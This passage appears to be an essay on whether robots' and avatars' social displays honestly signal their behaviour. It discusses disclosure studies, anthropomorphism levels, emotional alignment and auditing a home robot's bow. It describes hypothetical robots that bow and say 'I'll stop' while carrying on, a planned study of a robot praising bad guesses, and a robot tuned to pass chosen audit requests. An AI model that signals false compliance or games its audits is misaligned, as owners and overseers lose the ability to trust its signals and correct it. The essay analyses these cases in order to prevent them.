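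Even a clear result would not settle the legal question of whether the bow misled the owner who lost a passport. Ten extra owners in every hundred might count as a material effect across the whole group, but that owner might have been among the 40 who would have left the papers there anyway.

A company could also point to a disclosure in its defense, but telling the owner that the robot is an AI would not correct a false belief about what its arm will do. A line in the manual saying that the bow means only "command received" would be more relevant, but the FTC generally does not accept that fine print corrects a misleading overall impression. Visitors will not have read the manual, and the owner may have read it only once, a year before the robot bowed over the passport.

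## What constraints could make these displays honest?

Compensation for a lost passport comes too late for the owner to catch their flight. Designers could prevent such losses by changing what people believe about the robot or by changing the robot itself. They could have it announce that it is a machine, make it less like a person, keep its emotional appeal in proportion to what it is, or let it bow only when it is going to stop. Only the last of these makes the bow a reliable sign that the robot will stop. The others address mistakes that a reliable bow would not correct, such as a child's belief that a toy will miss them.

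### Telling people that it is a robot

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine is easy, and lawmakers already require it for many systems. But it makes displays less misleading only if people who know this respond differently to the machine's body language.

von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, tested this with 83 people in Los Angeles. An animated woman on a screen asked each of them three personal questions, the last about the biggest disappointment of their life. The researchers told half the participants that she was a computer program and the other half that she copied the movements of a person in another room. In fact, she was a program for everyone. With some participants she nodded as they talked, and with the rest she only blinked, breathed and shifted her posture.

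People said almost twice as much when the character nodded, an average of 226 words compared with 119. Believing she was a program made no detectable difference to how much they said, how they rated her or how much rapport they felt. Its only reliable effect was that they reported feeling more scared and ashamed afterwards. The nods also made her seem weaker and more naive, perhaps because a listener who nods at everything looks "very submissive", as the researchers put it. With only about 20 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of disclosure. They had also told the program group that the character could see and hear them, which may have encouraged people to treat her as a listener.

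Belief matters more for some quick reactions. In *I See What You Mean* (Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues, 2012), people saw a photograph of a robot's face looking to one side, then pressed a key to identify a letter. The robot's gaze did not predict where the letter would appear, but people who believed that a human controlled its eyes still responded 15 milliseconds sooner when it had looked towards the letter than when it had looked away. The difference was 4 or 5 milliseconds for people who believed it was only a robot, so disclosure would remove about two-thirds of the effect. The rest may not be social, because arrows also shift people's attention, as *Can the robot "see" what I see?* points out.

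Labels on pictures have a similarly partial effect. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces, some with labels such as "Made with AI". The labels drew attention, and incorrect labels prompted people to re-evaluate the faces. But the labels did not change where people looked first or how they processed the faces emotionally.

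A warm display can also make disclosure more necessary. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026), participants judged whether a human or a computer was controlling a virtual character. In interviews, thirteen cited steady eye contact as a reason for thinking a human was in control, and seven cited smiling. A company that adds both to its sales avatar will probably lead more customers to think they are talking to a person.

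What the notice says also matters. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 Dutch children aged eight or nine play with the robot Nao for about 12 minutes. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she explained what the robot lacked, saying for example that it could tell a story only because someone had put the story into its computer. With the others, she talked about unrelated things, such as the dragons in fairy tales. The explanations lowered the children's trust in the robot (3.89 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the others). Those children felt almost as close to it as the others did (3.75 compared with 3.89, a difference that could be chance).

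Earlier researchers had shown children how a robot was programmed, or introduced it as a machine, with little effect on how the children saw it. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that children can believe a robot is a machine and also believe it has a mind, so an explanation has to address whether it has a mind. By the same reasoning, a notice on the home robot would have to address what the bow means. People may also need frequent reminders. The experimenter interrupted the children more than once a minute, which few owners would tolerate from a product.

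Frequent reminders may also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the reminders some laws require could distress people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026). They also point out, as The Independent reported, that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them, so reminding them that it is a machine would not put them on their guard. Their opinion paper is about chatbots, and they accept that well-timed reminders can be useful in some situations.

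### Making the machine less like a person

Designers could also remove the features that people misread. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) propose four levels, based on whether a machine is presented as being like a human, acting on its own aims (agency), or having a lasting self with feelings and beliefs (selfhood).

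| Level | What the machine claims | Where it might be acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, none | Neither human-likeness nor agency | Robots that vacuum, deliver parcels or search for survivors |
| 1, transparent | Human-likeness, while making clear that it is only a machine | Most applications, including information assistants and service robots |
| 2, implicit | Human-likeness and agency, without correcting the user | Exercise coaches and children's educational tools, if there is a strong reason |
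| 3, explicit | Human-likeness, agency and selfhood | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide, or persuading a patient to keep taking vital medicine |

At every level, Babel and colleagues want the user or a guardian to consent in advance. Because people sign user agreements without reading them, they propose a conversation that goes through examples of what the machine may do and who is involved. This would suit a patient starting chemotherapy, but it is harder to see how a stranger on a bridge could have had that conversation before a robot says it will miss them.

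The framework is a draft, and nobody has tested whether designers would agree on a product's level or whether products at lower levels mislead people less. It also classifies what a machine claims, not what people believe. A robot in an earlier study asked people to leave the kitchen so that it could vacuum quickly and "party with you afterwards". Babel and colleagues put that joke at Level 3, although few people would have believed it.

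Limiting human-likeness can also make a machine worse at its job. Babel and colleagues want Level 1 to be the norm, but they acknowledge doubts about whether a tutor or companion can work if it keeps saying that it is just a robot. A scheduling assistant can admit that it has no aims of its own and work just as well, but a child may read more willingly to a robot that says it learns from listening, which is one of their examples for Level 2. Babel and colleagues call the resulting problem "Santa Claus AI", because somebody must decide when and how to tell the child the truth.

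For deference, the main weakness is that a machine can mislead at any level. The home robot is at Level 2 because it says "I'll stop," whether or not it does. Its maker could bring it down to Level 0 by replacing the voice and the bow with a green light. But if the light came on at every "stop" command, even when the robot didn't stop, the owner would lose the same papers.

### Matching emotional appeal to what the machine is

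In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue that designers should make artificial systems that prompt emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does and a car does not. Schwitzgebel and Sebo would therefore judge a display by whether the feelings it produces fit the system.

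A design can fail by making people care too much or too little about a machine. A toy that pleads but feels nothing may lead a family to spend money or attention on it that a person needed more. At the other extreme, Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an AI system with the full emotional life of a human adult, housed in a plain box. It wants to live, but it can only display a message that deleting the program will cancel its tasks, and ask the user to confirm with Y or N. Even users who knew about its emotions might find it easy to press Y.

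Designers can also get people to respond with the wrong emotion. In another of Schwitzgebel and Sebo's examples, a company builds digital assistants that can suffer and want time off. It designs them to seem content with a 168-hour week and to dismiss suggestions that they rest, because that makes them more productive. Their cheerful, obliging manner would then hide suffering that a decent user would want to know about. So the policy forbids designers to hide distress in a machine that feels it, as well as requiring them to remove a whimper from one that feels nothing. Schwitzgebel and Sebo do not claim that any such system exists, and say that one might never exist.

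They also explain why a label may not be enough. A user might read "I am not sentient" on a machine with an expressive face, believe the label, and still feel that the machine is sentient. The Dutch children's response was a little like this. They trusted the robot less after the explanations but felt about as close to it.

The policy is hard to apply while nobody knows which systems matter morally. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that it presupposes we can assess moral standing with reasonable confidence, and advises designers meanwhile to avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's answer is to design for uncertainty. Developers could, for example, train a language model to say that its status is uncertain and explain why, and give more expressive faces and voices to systems that are more likely to matter.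 The first suggestion is close to what Mustafa Suleyman criticises in Claude's training. The second is difficult because it isn't clear how a face could convey, say, a one-in-ten chance that the system matters morally.

If a system did have moral status, making its deference sincere would not remove every objection. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that it would be wrong to create AI persons who want nothing more than to serve, even if they enjoyed it, and compares this to creating a race of willing slaves. The home robot doesn't raise this problem as long as it is not a person. It can stop reliably without wanting to, as a car does when the driver brakes.

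### Tying displays to what the machine is about to do

The emotional policy is little help in predicting whether a robot will stop, because a machine without feelings can either obey or disobey. Engineers can make the bow informative by letting the robot bow only after its planner has cancelled the task. They can also use the arm itself as the display.

Roboticists call a movement *legible* if it lets people tell early what the robot is trying to do. Suppose a dirty plate and the papers lie side by side, and the owner thinks the robot is equally likely to reach for either. If the arm moves straight toward the plate, the first half of its path is perhaps 1.5 times as likely when the plate is the goal as when the papers are, so at that point the owner can be only 60 percent sure that the papers are safe. If the arm swings wide on the plate's side, the first half might be nine times as likely,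 and the owner can be 90 percent sure. The wider path takes longer, but it gives the owner more time to object if the robot has chosen the wrong object.

Pulling an arm back is also harder to fake than a bow. A robot that draws its arm back from the papers in response to "stop" has already begun to comply. It could reach out again a minute later, and researchers have built robot arms that feint, but a feint takes extra time and movement, unlike a false bow.

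*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) tested legibility along with *predictability* (how well a robot's behaviour matches what people expect) and *explainability* (how well people can understand why it acts as it does). All three affected whether people accepted the robot and how far they trusted its performance. Legibility and explainability also affected moral trust, the belief that a robot is sincere and well-meaning, but predictability had no significant effect on it. These are ratings of trust, so they do not show whether people became better at judging when to rely on the robot.

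*Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes another gaze experiment, by Abubshait and Wiese, that gives better evidence that people can learn to use a reliable display. Faces on a screen looked towards the place where a target would appear either 80 percent of the time or 50 percent, which is no better than chance. How strongly people followed the gaze depended on how reliable it was, not on whether the face was human or robotic. But people in such experiments see the outcome within a second, over and over. An owner who says "stop" to a robot twice a week would take much longer to learn how reliable its bow is.

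Hesitation could show that a robot is unsure. Suppose the home robot's software estimates the probability that each object on the table is rubbish. At 95 percent, the arm moves at its normal speed. At 55 percent, it slows down and pauses above the object for a second, which warns the owner and leaves time to rescue the object. For the pause to be honest, the estimates have to be sound, so that about 55 of every 100 objects rated at 55 percent are rubbish. If the software is overconfident and rates a passport as 95 percent likely to be rubbish, the arm will sweep it away without pausing.

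In the Swedish classroom experiment, students agreed less with the robot Furhat when it hesitated. A company that wants people to accept its robot's advice therefore has a reason to remove hesitation, even when the hesitation is warranted.

The *RoboLeaks* proposal applies the same idea to lying. Esposito and colleagues plan to have the robot Furhat help students with Mastermind, a game in which a player works out a hidden sequence of colours. In two versions of the experiment, the robot would sometimes praise a student's guess however bad it was. It would do so calmly in one version. In the other, it would widen its eyes as if afraid, blink 50 percent more often, raise its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on some words, repeat itself, and pause for up to half a second. In a third version, it would give only accurate feedback, in a neutral manner. The researchers expect students to trust the nervous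 liar more than the calm one, but less than the accurate robot. They had not run the experiment when they published the proposal in 2025.

If the robot showed these signs every time it lied and at no other time, they would be better evidence of lying than people ever give one another. According to research that Esposito and colleagues review, only a higher voice and wider pupils are particularly reliable signs of human lying, and even those seem to have become less useful. But students who learned the signs of lying from people may miss or misread the robot's, and a red light would be clearer. The robot's signs would also be false themselves, since they would show fear it doesn't feel. And if they lead students to keep trusting a robot that lies to them, whoever programs it could lose less by having it lie.

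When a machine seems to reveal a feeling involuntarily, that is also a design choice. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (2026), a language model chose a virtual human's body language to strengthen its words, soften them or "leak" something different. The same software could make an avatar seem to accidentally reveal fondness for a customer.

A company that ties a robot's displays to its internal states has to accept extra engineering, slower reactions, and customers seeing each time the robot does not bow. The most serious objection is that nobody outside the company can see whether the connection exists or still works. A planner may cancel a task while a fault keeps the arm moving, and a single model that produces both speech and movement may have no separate decision to connect the bow to. Measurements inside such a model might help, but somebody still has to compare the display with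 what the robot does.

### Auditing the bow

Suppose a tester asks the home robot to stop 200 times. It stops 160 times and carries on 40 times. It bows in 152 of the 160 cases when it stops (95 percent) and in 36 of the 40 when it carries on (90 percent). The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. Engineers then connect the bow to the planner, and in a second test the robot bows in only 4 of the 40 failures to stop. The ratio rises to 0.95 divided by 0.10, or 9.5.

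| | Original robot | Robot with the bow connected to the planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bows when it stops | 152 of 160 | 152 of 160 |
| Bows when it carries on | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Likelihood ratio of a bow | 1.06 | 9.5 |
| Chance that it stops, given a bow | 81% | 97% |
| Chance that it stops, given no bow | 67% | 18% |

Before seeing any reaction, the owner should put the chance of a stop at 80 percent. The original robot's bow raises that to only 81 percent, so the owner learns almost nothing from it. With the second robot, the owner can go back to the stove after a bow, and should grab the papers if the robot doesn't bow.

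A robot can have a high ratio and still rarely obey. Suppose a robot stopped only 20 times in 200, and bowed in 19 of those cases and in 18 of the 180 failures. Its ratio would also be 9.5 (95 percent divided by 10 percent), but it would stop after only 19 of its 37 bows, just over half. An auditor should therefore set the standard for the chance that a robot stops after it bows. For that chance to reach 95 percent, a robot that stops 80 percent of the time needs a ratio of at least 4.75, while one that stops half the time needs at least 19.

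Two hundred requests may also be too few. The ratio of 9.5 is based on only four false bows, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 24, and the second robot might still miss the 95 percent standard. If another 200 requests gave the same proportions, the lower end would rise to about 4.9, just enough to pass. At two minutes each, 400 requests would take about 13 hours. More obedient robots take longer to audit because they fail less often. If a robot ignores one request in a hundred, it would take about 4,000 requests to produce 40 failures.

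Before starting, the tester also has to define how long the arm may take to stop, whether putting down a glass counts as carrying on, and what counts as a bow. The people who judge the bows should watch video that does not show the arm, since anyone who has seen it stop may be more likely to see humility in a small nod. The test should include hard cases, such as commands given by a visitor, in a noisy room or when a task is nearly finished, because otherwise a robot that obeys only easy commands would pass.

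Warmth needs a different test. A sales avatar that is warm in every conversation is just as warm when it offers a bad contract as when it offers a good one, so its warmth doesn't help customers tell which they are getting. An auditor could send in testers whose best contract is already known and count how often the avatar mentions it. If it usually does, customers who trust the avatar because it is warm will at least usually hear about the contract that suits them best. If it doesn't, the company could change the avatar's instructions or make it less warm.

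### Displays that can stay free

Auditing every display would make little sense, because many of them comfort people, help them learn or make work go smoothly, and nobody relies on them to predict what a machine will do next. For example, a robotic seal closes its eyes when a patient strokes it, but this implies no commitment to any later behavior.

Therapy is a harder case. The nods in von der Pütten and colleagues' experiment got people to say more about themselves, which a counselling program might reasonably want. The software produced most of them from the speaker's voice and head movements, without understanding the words. That is harmless if the aim is to get someone talking. But someone who tells a nodding avatar that they are in danger may believe they have asked for help, so the system should nod at that moment only if it has detected the danger and alerted someone.

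People with dementia may benefit most from comforting displays and be least able to understand an explanation of them. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) examines which design features could disguise that such robots are artificial, and cites scholars who argue that people can form false beliefs without anyone intending to deceive them. A patient can't consent on the basis of a disclosure they forget within minutes, so a guardian has to decide. The guardian might accept a robot that seems pleased to see the patient, but should be much stricter about one that seems to agree to fetch a nurse.

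When a teaching robot looks delighted by a student's answer, the display can be honest even if the robot feels no delight, as long as the answer is right. In teamwork, a robot's quick nod can simply mean that it has heard. The honesty of both displays depends on a fact that someone can check, not on the robot's feelings.

The constraints can be loosest in play. Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction and role-play, in which people may grieve for a character and then return to their ordinary attitudes. They compare this with children who shout "ouch" while laughing, and with the safe words that let people stop a performance. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, people enjoyed the robot's trick but trusted the robot less afterwards. A robot playing a cowardly butler can grovel as much as its owner likes, provided that saying "stop" still ends the performance and the owner can tell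 which displays are not part of the act.

### Who should carry out the audit, and who should answer for it?

The company could audit its robots most cheaply, because it has the program, the records and thousands of robots in use. But it gains from false bows, and it could train the robots to do well on the requests it had chosen for the test. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by selling diesel cars whose software recognised a test and cut pollution only while it lasted. An independent laboratory should therefore choose the requests, keep them secret and buy its robots from an ordinary shop. If the company pays for the audit, a regulator or a consumer group should choose the laboratory, because one that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

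Records from people's homes would show failures that laboratory researchers don't think to test for, and would supply the thousands of requests needed to test an obedient robot. But collecting them means recording people at home. The robot could instead count its own bows and stops and send only the totals, which an auditor could check against recordings from a sample of volunteers.

When a robot fails, the company that sells it should normally be held responsible. The company chose to combine the bow with the planner, and it is usually the only party that can change both. The animator who made the bow and the supplier of the language model may each have delivered what they promised. Responsibility shifts if somebody else alters the robot. For example, if a hotel rewrites the robot's instructions so that it finishes cleaning a room whatever the guest says, the hotel should be held responsible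 for the robot's bows from then on.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that governments might let companies sell clearly labeled, emotionally misleading products to adults, but perhaps not to children. That compromise suits a companion whose buyer wants the illusion, but it suits a robot's false bow less well because a visitor who reaches across the table did not choose the robot.

Publishing a failed test result would add to the penalty for a bow that falsely signals deference, but a recall or a forced update would help owners more than publicity or a fine. After any update to the planner, the voice or the gestures, the laboratory has to retest whether the robot stops when asked.
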